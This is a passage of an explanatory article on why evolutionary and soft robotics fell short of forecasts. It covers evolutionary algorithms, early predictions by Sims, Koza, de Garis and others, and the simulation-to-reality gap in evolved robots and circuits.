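# Why evolutionary and soft robotics fell short of their early forecasts

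## How a robot is evolved

Evolutionary robotics uses evolutionary algorithms to design robots. An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the process. The field took shape in the early 1990s at laboratories in the United States, Switzerland, Britain and Italy. Some researchers expected that with more computing power the method would progress from simple crawling machines to intelligent ones, but evolved robots stayed simple. Soft robotics, a neighbouring field that builds machines from flexible materials such as silicone, also spread more slowly than its advocates had hoped. There are several competing explanations, and most depend on some detail of how the method works.

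### The evolutionary loop

The review article *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes the standard procedure. A computer generates a first population of candidates at random. To evaluate each one, it translates the candidate's code into a robot or part of one, lets the robot act in its environment for a while, and scores the result. The better candidates become parents. The computer copies them with small random changes (mutation) or combines pieces of two parents in one child (crossover), evaluates the children, and repeats the process until it reaches a preset limit or finds a good enough candidate.

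In an invented example, an engineer wants a small four-legged robot to walk and describes each gait by three numbers: stride length, strides per second, and how far the hind legs lag behind the front legs, as a percentage of one stride. A gait's score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. The computer picks six gaits at random, A to F, and the robot tries each one. After every round, the computer keeps the best three gaits and replaces the other three with children.

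| Gait | Stride (cm) | Strides per second | Hind-leg lag (%) | Origin | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 10 | random | 14 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 50 | random | 23 |
| C | 4 | 1.5 | 40 | random | 41 |
| D | 9 | 2.0 | 0 | random | 0 |
| E | 5 | 1.0 | 70 | random | 31 |
| F | 3 | 2.0 | 90 | random | 18 |
| G | 4 | 1.8 | 40 | C, mutated | 47 |
| H | 5 | 1.5 | 40 | stride from E, the rest from C | 52 |
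| I | 5 | 1.0 | 85 | E, mutated | 22 |
| J | 5 | 1.8 | 40 | stride from H, the rest from G | 58 |
| K | 5 | 1.5 | 48 | H, mutated | 55 |
| L | 7 | 1.8 | 40 | G, mutated | 9 |

In the random population, D falls over at once and C does best. C, E and B survive, and their children G, H and I replace the other three. H does better than both its parents. I does worse than its parent E, which is common because mutations are random. In the next round, H, G and C survive and produce J, K and L. Across the three populations, the best distance rises from 41 to 52 to 58 centimetres and the population average from 21 to 36 to 44. This takes twelve evaluations and does not require the engineer to know how a four-legged robot should walk.

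Real runs are larger. The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* uses a population of 100 and a limit of 10,000 evaluations to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Selection is also usually less strict than in the example. Most algorithms choose parents by a kind of lottery that favours high scores, so a weak candidate keeps a small chance of having offspring. Without that chance, the search can get stuck on a local optimum, a design better than all its close variants but worse than some quite different one. The walking robot already faces this risk. All six gaits in its final population descend from C and have a lag between 40 and 48 per cent. If a much better gait exists at 90 per cent, the population no longer contains anything near it. This loss of variety is called premature convergence.

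### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

The three numbers in each row of the table are a genotype, the coded description that the computer mutates. The phenotype is what the computer or the engineer builds from it, here a robot that walks in a particular way. Mutation and crossover change only the code, but the score depends only on how the finished robot behaves, and a small change in the code can cause a large change in behaviour. For example, L differs from G in only one number but barely moves from the starting line.

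The choice of code also limits what the search can find. No series of mutations will give the example robot a gait in which its left legs move differently from its right legs, because none of the three numbers encodes that difference. Some researchers therefore use genotypes that hold rules for growing a structure instead of a list of its parts. One rule can apply many times, so a short genotype can produce a large robot with repeated limbs.

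The fitness function is the score the algorithm uses throughout a run to decide which candidates to copy. If it counts only distance, the search will favour a gait that drains the battery or veers off course whenever that gait travels even a centimetre further. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as the review, distinguish functional measures, such as the speed of a robot's wheels, from behavioural ones, such as the distance the robot covers. Much of the method's appeal was that an experimenter could score distance without knowing which movements solve the task, knowledge that scoring wheel speed requires.

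An evaluation is one test of one candidate, either in simulation or on a physical robot. Silva and colleagues note that most researchers evolve candidates in simulation and then transfer the winner to a physical robot, because simulated tests usually take less time and do not wear out hardware. The drawback is the reality gap, the loss of performance when a design made in simulation runs on a physical machine.

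### Controllers and bodies

The simplest way to use evolution is to take a finished robot and evolve only its controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby et al., 2005) describes doing this with Sony's four-legged entertainment robots, in a full-scale version of the example above. The genotype was a list of gait parameters, and the robot scored each gait with its own sensors and ran the algorithm on its own processor. On both robots tested, evolution found better gaits than people had developed by hand, and one evolved gait went into the first consumer version of the AIBO robot dog.

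A robot controlled by a list of gait parameters cannot respond to much. For behaviour that depends on what the robot senses, researchers mostly evolve artificial neural networks, in which simple units add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. The genotype is typically the list of weights. According to the 2015 review, neural networks are preferred because they can take raw sensor values, send low-level commands to motors, and in principle reproduce any function to any precision.

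Evolving the body as well means that the genotype must also describe parts and how they fit together. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (Mertan and Cheney, 2025) uses about the smallest version of this problem that is still interesting. Its simulated robots are two-dimensional and built from square blocks, called voxels, on a three-by-three grid. Each cell is empty or holds one of four kinds of block: soft, rigid, one the controller can stretch horizontally, or one it can stretch vertically. Five options in each of nine cells give 5⁹, or nearly two million, arrangements. Mertan and Cheney count 1,305,840 of these as viable bodies, which need at least three stretching blocks.

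The controller makes up most of these small robots' genotype. It has 34 inputs (two coordinates for each of up to 16 points on the body, plus the robot's velocity in two directions), 32 units in the middle layer and 9 outputs, one for each cell. With one weight per connection and one bias for each middle and output unit, it has 34 × 32 + 32 + 32 × 9 + 9 = 1,417 parameters. A mutation either changes one voxel or adds random noise to the weights, and there is no crossover. A child with a new body therefore inherits a controller that evolved for its parent's body.

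Evolved bodies have been much rarer than evolved controllers, especially in physical robots. According to Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), some twenty years of research had produced only a handful of physical robots with evolved bodies.

### Artificial life and soft robotics

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes built in software, hardware or chemistry. In *Artificial life* (2003), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls simulations "soft" artificial life, machines "hard" and attempts to make living systems out of biochemicals "wet", and he places evolutionary robotics in the hard branch. The borders are loose, since the virtual creatures of Karl Sims, which inspired much later work on robot bodies, existed only in simulation. Some evolution in artificial life needs no fitness function of the kind described above. In Tierra, a system by the biologist Thomas Ray,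 short computer programs copy themselves in a shared memory, with occasional errors, and the system deletes older programs to make room for new ones. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, without anyone scoring them. Work of this kind aims to understand life in general. Many evolutionary roboticists share that aim, while others only want a better way to engineer a robot.

Soft robotics starts from materials. Rus and Tolley (2015), in *Design, fabrication and control of soft robots*, contrast soft robots with conventional ones, which engineers build from rigid members connected at discrete joints because such systems are precise, predictable and easy to model. An octopus moves and grasps with great skill without a skeleton, and soft roboticists try to get similar abilities from largely compliant bodies. *A Survey on Soft Robot Adaptability* (2025) lists the advantages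 as compliance, greater safety and more degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The extra degrees of freedom also make soft robots harder to model. Six angles fix the pose of a rigid arm with six joints, but a silicone arm can bend anywhere along its length, and a push at one end changes the shape of the rest.

Engineers design most soft robots by hand, so soft robotics is not a branch of evolutionary robotics. The two fields overlap when researchers use evolution to design soft bodies that are too hard to design by intuition. Silva and colleagues cite work from 2012 in which Jonathan Hiller and Hod Lipson evolved and then fabricated freeform soft robots that moved forward as their material swelled and shrank. Later researchers built their soft robots from voxels, and in 2021 they gained a shared benchmark, Evolution Gym, whose simulator Mertan and Cheney also use. *EvoGymCM* (2026)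 extends that benchmark by letting the search vary the material's stiffness as well. In this line of research, "soft robot" usually means a simulated robot, not a physical device such as a silicone gripper in a factory.

### Three kinds of learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against effort. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) trace the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 recorded how many repetitions a person needs to memorise nonsense syllables. They also warn that researchers use the term for different plots. Three such plots matter in the history of evolved robots, and each supports a different kind of forecast.

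**Fitness over the generations of one run.** This plot follows a single population, like the sequence 41, 52, 58 in the walking example. Viering and Loog would call it a training curve. According to the textbook chapter, fitness in evolutionary algorithms usually rises quickly at first and then flattens, with clearly more gained in the first half of a run than in the second, so very long runs may not be worth the effort. The early rise is steep partly because the run starts from random designs, which almost any selection improves.

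In a plot of results against computing power, each point is a complete run, or the average of many, and the horizontal axis is the amount of computing used. More computing can allow a larger population, more generations, longer tests or a more detailed simulator. Even if a run has stopped improving, more computing might produce a better robot, because a larger population might keep a line of descent that the smaller one lost. Rapid improvement within a run is also not evidence that ten times the computing would produce a much better robot.

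The best-studied related plot shows a learning program's error against the amount of training data. The error often follows a power law, error = *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ, where *n* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.5, halving the error takes four times the data, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount. On logarithmic axes the same curve is a straight line and looks like steady progress. But Viering and Loog find no shape that holds for all learners. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured such curves for 32 learning methods on up to 265 sets of tabular data. About 15 per cent of the curves departed significantly from the expected pattern, in which error keeps falling but more and more slowly. Curves can also cross, so a method that does better than another with little data may do worse with more.

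Silva and colleagues describe demonstrations that could be plotted by year. In 1992 a group in California evolved controllers for a six-legged robot. In 2000 Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved bodies and controllers together and printed the results in plastic. In 2006 a four-legged robot learned to cope with damage to a leg, and in 2016 a swarm of robots with evolved controllers monitored an area of open water. The dates are exact, but the height of each point is a matter of judgement, because the robots did different things and no common score covers them. Each point is also the best result that some laboratory chose to publish. The time axis combines many changes, including cheaper computers, better simulators, new algorithms and more researchers. A line through these points can rise because people keep attempting new kinds of task, even if no robot gets better at an old one.

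## What was forecast and what followed

Between 1990 and 2010, several researchers made written forecasts of what artificial evolution would produce. A few forecasts included dates and quantities. Others described only a general direction, such as a growing number of inventions or a route to intelligent behaviour, and are harder to check. Nearly all included reservations, which press accounts sometimes left out.

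### Sims's virtual creatures

The best-known early result came from computer graphics. In 1994 Karl Sims, of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, presented a program that evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated animals together. Each creature was made of rigid blocks connected by joints and moved either on land, with gravity and friction, or in a simplified version of water.

Sims's genotype was a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node described one kind of body part, including its size, its type of joint and how far the joint could bend. Each arrow specified where to attach the next part, and at what angle and scale. An arrow could lead back to its own node, so a single node with a repeat limit could produce a snake-like chain of segments. Two arrows from the body to the same leg node, one mirrored, gave a matching pair of legs, and a mutation in that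 node changed both. Other mutations added nodes, so creatures could become more complex during a run.

Each node contained a second, smaller graph for the circuitry of that body part. When the program copied a limb, it copied the limb's circuit too, so every flipper of a four-flippered swimmer had its own small controller. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. The outputs of artificial neurons drove the joints. These neurons could apply any of 23 functions to their inputs, from simple sums to memory, and some produced a regular oscillation without any input.

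Sims typically used a population of 300 creatures. The program tested each one for about ten seconds of simulated time, kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with offspring. It made 40 per cent of the offspring from one parent, 30 per cent by crossover and 30 per cent by grafting, which redirects an arrow in one parent's graph to a node in the other's. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations. Running 100 generations required at most 30,000 tests and took about three hours on a Connection Machine CM-5 with 32 processors.

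Sims evolved creatures separately for swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. When scoring swimmers, he gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a creature could not win with one strong push. Before testing walkers, he let each creature settle on the ground, because a tall one could otherwise gain speed by falling over. Many of the swimmers just paddled or wagged a tail, but some rowed with symmetrical flippers and others wound through the water like snakes. On land a surprising number shuffled or hobbled, while a few crawled on leg-like limbs or hopped. Some of the light-followers tracked the light wherever Sims moved it, and others failed to turn towards it from certain angles. He selected the creatures he published from the most successful of many runs.

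Sims ended the paper by suggesting that, as computers grew more powerful, virtual characters might be limited by people's ability to design them rather than by the computing they required. Evolution needs no designer, and a genotype that can grow puts no limit on complexity. He concluded that such methods would perhaps provide "a practical pathway toward the creation of intelligent behavior". This forecast was tentative and undated, and the main use he stated for the method was animation. His evidence was four behaviours, and only light-following required a creature to respond to anything beyond its own body and the ground.

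### The Sussex argument

In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), of the University of Sussex, gave a general reason to expect evolution to outperform human designers. They began with the difficulty of designing a controller by hand. Traditional robotics divided the job into perception, planning and action, and treated each separately. Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead divided it into behaviours, each wired from sensors to motors, and added them one layer at a time. With either method, the designer has to foresee how the parts will affect one another, directly and through the robot's surroundings.

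Harvey and colleagues argued that the difficulty of hand design can grow with the number of possible interactions between parts, which rises much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, twenty form 190, and larger groups can interact as well. They thought hand design was probably already reaching its limits for real robots doing useful things. Evolution avoids the problem because selection removes controllers whose parts work badly together, so nobody has to foresee the interactions. Natural evolution proved that this was possible, "given appropriate resources". They concluded that evolution could be expected to replace hand design.

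Their own results were much more modest than the conclusion. They had evolved controllers for a simulated wheeled robot, which had six touch sensors and roamed office-like rooms. They warned that evolution was "no short-cut recipe", since a more complex brain would need a longer history of selection. They also strongly doubted that simulation would remain workable as robots and their surroundings became more complicated, and expected that researchers would need ways to test many generations in the real world.

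*Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, 1993), the journal version, made a weaker claim. A heading in the 1992 version had stated that interesting robots "are too difficult to design", and the 1993 version changed this to "may be too difficult to design". It added that manual design should not be ruled out entirely, but kept the forecast that evolution would take over.

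The argument contains two predictions, and only the first came true. Hand-written control did prove limiting, and engineers now train the controllers of some of the most capable legged robots in simulation. But evolution did not replace it. In a 2016 survey of the field, Silva and colleagues judged evolved controllers mostly uncompetitive with human designs. The argument was weak because the failure of hand design leads to evolution only if no other automatic method is available. Cliff and colleagues did consider controllers that organise themselves through experience, but set them aside for the time being, arguing that newborn animals already have basic behaviours. They planned to add learning within a robot's lifetime later.

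### Koza's inventions and the NASA antenna

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, which may contain instructions for building something else, such as an electrical circuit. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) listed 76 results that he considered as good as human work. A result qualified if it met at least one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, being publishable as new science, or holding its own against human entrants in a competition.

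Some of these results are impressive. Koza described six patented circuits and six patented optical lens systems whose functions genetic programming had reproduced. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the original patent, and the other five solved the problem differently. His group also received a patent for two evolved inventions. But the criteria were broad enough that the robotics entries included a program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs in a robot soccer competition.

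Koza predicted that more computing power would bring "an increasing flow of more human-competitive results", and more impressive ones. He based this mainly on his own group's experience, in which results had become more substantial with each roughly tenfold increase in computing. He calculated that if computing capacity continued to double every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after ten years. After twenty years it would take 0.01 per cent of the original time, which is about 29 seconds, not the 48 Koza gives.

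He acknowledged that computing time is hard to compare between research groups, and that simulators used most of it. He also listed the kinds of problem for which the method should be especially productive, including those with a clear objective and a good simulator, where an approximate answer is acceptable and small improvements are valuable.

An antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission fits that list almost exactly. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that they evolved it with two algorithms, one that used a branching set of construction instructions as the genotype and one that used a list of numbers. They built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. When the planned orbit changed and the antenna had to meet new requirements, the team made small changes to the algorithms and evolved another design. The first design took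 the computers about ten hours and the redesign took less than a month, according to SpaceNews. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, gives the launch date of the three satellites as 22 March 2006.

The evolved antenna was an engineering success on a task with a human competitor and a physical test. But designing it was much easier than designing a robot. Engineers had already chosen the basic form, a single wire, and evolution searched for the best way to shape it. An antenna does not have to walk or react to anything, so it needs no controller, and a simulator can predict its performance well.

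Koza's forecast is hard to prove wrong. He didn't say how quickly the results should arrive, and their number can rise simply because more people try the method. A fairer test is whether designs of one kind became more capable as computers became faster. The later record shows little sign that evolved robots did.

### De Garis's artificial brain

Hugo de Garis, who led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, made the most exact forecast. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a 1997 talk, he expected to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. His group had already made circuits containing 10 million neurons. He added that brain-like computers should generate a trillion-dollar industry in 20 years.

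The plan relied on special hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine. CAM stands for cellular automata machine, a computer for grids of simple cells that change according to their neighbours' states. The machine would evolve neural network modules of roughly 100 neurons, each in less than a second. People would decide what each module should do and how to connect the modules. The first brain would have 10,000 modules and control a life-sized robot kitten called Robokoneko.

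At 100 neurons per module, the kitten's brain would have a million neurons, a thousandth of the promised billion. A billion neurons would take ten million modules. De Garis proposed a brain of that size, as a Japanese national project with 2,000 "evolutionary engineers", but he scheduled it for 2000 to 2005. At one module per second, the machine could evolve ten million modules in about four months, but people would still have to specify what each one was for, which comes to 5,000 specifications per engineer.

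By January 1999 the plan was much smaller. *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999), a news item from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported a target of 40 million neurons in up to 32,000 modules. An abstract for a later talk at the Krasnow Institute described the billion neurons as the project's "original aim". De Garis also set a modest test of success, which was that the robot kitten should keep an average person amused for half an hour. He told Bashor that brain building was hardly mainstream and that his laboratory was "a bit fringey", so his forecasts should not be taken to represent the whole field.

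In a technical report, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara scheduled the first brain for 1999, but a later version of the plan moved the start to 2000. The American company Genobyte did build the hardware. A press profile of the company, *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, reported that the machine had 74.5 million neurons and that Guinness had named it the world's most complex artificial brain. The neuron count is close to the maximum the machine was designed to hold and does not measure what the brain could do. The cat the reporter saw was a simulation on a laptop.

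De Garis wrote an account of the project's end, which the writer Damien Broderick reposted on a mailing list (Broderick, 2002, *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*).

In 2000 Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels where de Garis then worked, bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. It ran badly at first because the building lacked proper cooling and wiring. Starlab did not pay the full price, the machine's designer switched it off over the internet, and in 2001 the laboratory went bankrupt. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. He wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds, and guessed that the machines in Japan and Europe were sitting unused.

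De Garis blamed the bankruptcy for the failure. That explains why the work stopped in 2001, but not why the planned brain had already shrunk by 96 per cent two years earlier. The boldest claims, the billion neurons and the trillion dollars, come from his own abstract, not from reporters. By 2002 he had a new forecast, that quantum computing would largely put an end to evolutionary computation.

### Forecasts of artificial life

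The broadest forecasts concerned artificial life in general. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin wrote that "a new class of organisms is likely to emerge" within 50 to 100 years. People would design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve by themselves. Farmer and Belin expected this to be the most significant event in history since human beings appeared.

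The forecast treated hardware and software separately. It assumed that computing power would keep growing about a thousandfold every 20 years, as it had in the past. It estimated that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of 10¹² bits per second. Computers would reach that level by about 2025. Even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only 20 years.

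They had no such curve for software. They wanted programs that could survive small random changes, learn from experience and write other programs, but they did not know how to make them. They wrote that artificial life "should fully emerge by the middle" of the twenty-first century if the field needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but might come much later if it needed a long series of specialised discoveries. They ended by admitting that they had "intentionally been provocative" and that their vision might be inaccurate.

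The hardware half of the forecast came true early, as ordinary servers passed 10¹² bits per second well before 2025. Farmer and Belin also thought it quite possible that scientists would read the whole human genome by 2000, and the Human Genome Project announced a working draft in June of that year. The main forecast, for 2040 to 2090, is not yet due. It will be hard to judge because the new organisms were supposed to be alive under any reasonable definition, and Farmer and Belin conceded that nobody had a good one. They also suggested that, in a sense, artificial life had already arrived with computer viruses and genetic engineering.

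In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) proposed a way to speed up the evolution of complex programs. In Tierra, his system of self-copying programs, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly would beat anything longer, so complexity brought no advantage. Ray wanted to spread Tierra across thousands of computers on the internet, using processing time that their owners did not need. More time would be free at night, so programs that could sense conditions and move around the world with the darkness would have an advantage. Ray expected that once programs became more complex, they would have to adapt to each other, as species in a rainforest do, and that this would lead to further complexity.

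Ray said he aimed for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid spread of complex animals that began more than 500 million years ago. He relied mostly on that analogy for evidence, because evolution in machine code had so far worked with programs of under 100 bytes. But by Ray's own dates, life had remained single-celled for almost three billion years before the explosion, and he admitted that without the right conditions the digital version might take millions of years.

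Ray called it "an open question" whether evolution could reach such complexity in computers, and wrote that nobody knew how long it would take. He also thought evolved programs were much less likely to control robots than to find their way around a network. A press account preserved by Elon University, however, describes a "plan to colonize the Net" and calls him "confident" of the result. The network version ran later in the decade, but no digital Cambrian explosion followed.

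### How complex evolved robots became

Sims had needed a supercomputer. About six years later, in 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system on mid-range desktop computers, as they report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Their work is the simplest test of the computing forecasts. With the same population size and number of generations as Sims, a run took four to eight hours on a single machine. Many of their swimmers looked like snakes, and others kicked, paddled or moved like a corkscrew.

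Taylor and Massey found it remarkable how little anyone had done to extend Sims's results. They suggested this might be because computing had been expensive and realistic physics hard to program. Cheap computers and ready-made physics software had just removed both obstacles, and Taylor and Massey expected interest to keep growing.

Computers continued to improve, but the robots changed little. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) reports that the creatures in Sims's published figures had an average of 6.042 segments, most with a few neurons each. Later surveys of evolved robots showed no significant increase in size or complexity. Researchers had tried better search methods, better genotypes and harder environments, but none of these had obviously surpassed Sims's work.

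The number of segments is a rough measure, partly because experimenters limited it. Sims discarded creatures with more than a set number of parts before testing them, and Taylor and Massey usually set the maximum between four and ten. An average of six is therefore weak evidence of how large a body evolution could have produced. Behaviour is better evidence. The soft robots that Cheney and colleagues evolved could have up to 1,000 small cells, far more parts than any of Sims's creatures, but their task was still to travel as far as possible.

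Physical robots had not advanced further than simulated ones. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in Robohub in 2015 that researchers had so far evolved only very simple robots with very simple behaviours. His examples ran from the Golem machines of 2000 to RoboGen, a set of free design tools and printable parts. RoboGen made the method available to far more people, but he considered it conceptually close to Golem. The published record may overstate progress, since Cheney and colleagues note that many researchers had failed to evolve bodies and controllers at scale but rarely published the failures.

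More capable machines appeared in 2025. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* describes robots that an algorithm assembles from identical building blocks, each a leg that can operate on its own. The paper presents them as the first automatically designed agile land robots. In the three decades after Sims, automatically designed land robots had made preprogrammed movements, without sensor feedback, in highly simplified indoor settings.

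The new robots are agile largely because people designed the leg and an algorithm determined how to combine copies of it. The algorithm searches a compressed numerical map of possible designs, and any given design may be missing from that map. The robots still need help to attach new modules or repair themselves.

The search controlled even less of the body in Dogger, a four-legged robot that ran outdoors in 2026. In *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), engineers first trained one controller that could adapt to different versions of the body. They then used it to choose the shape of the legs and the springiness of the knees for each task. The chosen designs saved energy on the physical robot as well as in simulation. But the search could favour only bodies that suited the existing controller. It could not have produced a snake or a hopping machine, both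 of which Sims's program found by starting from random blocks, though only in simulation.

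## First explanation: simulated designs failed in reality

Many robots that did well in simulation worked badly as physical machines. Rodney Brooks had predicted this in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992). He thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail on real ones, because the behaviour of real sensors and motors is very hard to simulate. He also warned that researchers who rarely tested their work on a physical robot would spend much of their effort on problems that never occur outside simulation.

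*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains that a simulator includes only some features of the real world and models even those inaccurately. A controller can therefore fail because it depends on something that exists only in the simulator, or on something real that the simulator gets slightly wrong. Building a better simulator helps only up to a point. Jakobi was replying to Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff, who had argued in 1996 that as robots became more complicated, accurate simulators would run so slowly, or take so long to build, that they would save no time over tests on the robots themselves. If they were right, the reality gap would explain why evolved robots stayed simple.

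### Why selection favours simulator errors

An engineer who designs a robot with a simulator usually knows where the simulator is inaccurate and avoids relying on those parts. An evolutionary algorithm selects designs only by their score in the simulator, so if an error in the simulated physics makes some designs faster, the algorithm copies them just as it would good ones.

Karl Sims warned in 1994 that evolving virtual creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even rounding errors. In one of his own simulations, a mistake in how the program conserved momentum let creatures move by hitting themselves with their own paddles.

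A simple model shows how the effect depends on the amount of searching. Suppose that a design's simulated score is its real performance plus an error. Among random designs, the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of a high-scoring design's advantage then comes from error. The error averages about 1.8 standard deviations in the best of 100 designs and about 3.1 in the best of 100,000. A longer search therefore widens the gap between simulated and real performance, although in this model the real robot improves as well. If a few designs benefit from very large errors, such as a bug that provides free energy, a long search is likely to find one of them, and its real performance may be poor.

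### The Golem project

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) describes the best-known test of evolved bodies outside a simulator. Lipson and Pollack's program, Golem, built robots from bars, artificial neurons and linear actuators, which are motors that lengthen or shorten a bar. Each run started with 200 machines that had no bars or neurons. Mutations could change a bar's length or a connection's weight, add or remove parts, split a bar, or turn a bar into an actuator by connecting it to a neuron. Fitness was the distance a machine's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network.

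Usually nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a machine could move only if it had a network whose output changed and that network was connected to a bar. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and took about 100,000 evaluations. The successful machines typically had around 20 parts. None had sensors, so they could move in patterns but could not react to anything.

To make transfer to reality easier, Lipson and Pollack limited their simulator to slow movement, in which the machine was balanced at every moment, because such movement is simpler to reproduce than running or jumping. They built three of the winning machines. A program converted each design into a solid model with joints, and a 3D printer made the body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours. People only had to snap in the motors.

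| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance in reality, corrected for scale (cm) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 99.7% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 37.8% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27.5% |

The pusher performed best of the three in simulation but kept the smallest share of its performance in reality. The tetrahedron was the worst in simulation and the best in reality. Lipson and Pollack attributed the losses mainly to limbs slipping on the floor, which meant that the simulator's friction model was unrealistic. Without sensors, the robots could not detect or correct a slip. Three selected machines are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern would be expected if selection had favoured designs that benefited from the friction error.

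Lipson and Pollack still considered the transfer a success, because each robot moved by the same mechanical principle as its simulated version. They acknowledged that the robots were fairly simple compared with machines made by human engineers. They also thought that better simulators, smaller components and printers that could embed circuits and motors might lead to self-sustaining progress, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had called "escape velocity". The distances in the table gave little reason to expect this soon, since two of the three robots lost most of their simulated speed on a flat floor.

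### Mapping the gap

A later experiment measured the reality gap much more thoroughly. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) used a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait depended on only two numbers. They ran ten evolutionary searches in simulation and tested the best gait from each on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 129 centimetres in ten seconds in simulation, but only 41 centimetres in reality. The distances also varied more on the robot, with a standard deviation of 43 centimetres, compared with less than 6 in simulation.

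With only two numbers to vary, the team could map almost every possible gait. They ran 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks of high performance, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. The two maps matched in a small region around a single peak, where gaits covered more than 90 centimetres in both simulation and reality. Those gaits were about as good as hand-tuned ones.

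The simulator was therefore accurate enough to find a decent gait, but researchers could not tell from a simulated score which peaks were real. Most of the false peaks came from gaits that involved slipping or unstable movement, because a small error in the simulated contact between foot and floor can change such a gait completely.

### Thompson's chip

Testing every candidate on real hardware removes the need for a simulator, but an evolved design can still depend too closely on its test conditions. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a user can reconnect by loading new instructions. The circuit used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, was encoded in a genotype of 1,800 bits, and had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. The task was difficult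 because each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals the circuit had to time.

A computer loaded each of 50 candidates onto the chip, fed it ten half-second tones and measured the output. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors and used only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their values constant. He thought they probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

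The circuit worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the final population worked almost perfectly in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

Thompson wondered whether the circuit would work on a second chip of the same model. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested this with a different circuit, an oscillator evolved on a modern chip. They loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C also made the circuit fail until the chip cooled. The chips were similar enough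 that an oscillator the team had designed by hand ran on four of them at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. Differences that changed this oscillator's frequency by a few per cent were enough to make the evolved circuit fail.

Thompson suggested testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. A circuit would then score well only if it worked on all of them. The more successful remedies for simulated robots use the same principle.

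### Sampling, noise and minimal simulations

One early remedy was to build the simulator from measurements. An experimenter places the physical robot at many distances and angles from a wall, records what each sensor returns, and has the simulator look up these values instead of calculating them. The experimenter similarly measures how the wheels respond to motor commands. Because real readings fluctuate, the simulator also adds random noise to the recorded values.

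However, adding too much noise to a simulator can also cause failures. In experiments from 1995, Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey simulated more noise than the real robot had. Some controllers evolved to rely on the extra noise, so they scored well in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi concluded that the simulator should change between trials, instead of having the same noise in every trial. His method starts with a distinction between two parts of a simulation. The base set consists of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, such as the way the wheels respond to commands. Implementation aspects are everything else that a controller might come to depend on, although it has no basis in reality. They include arbitrary values that the programmer fills in to make the simulation complete. The procedure is as follows:

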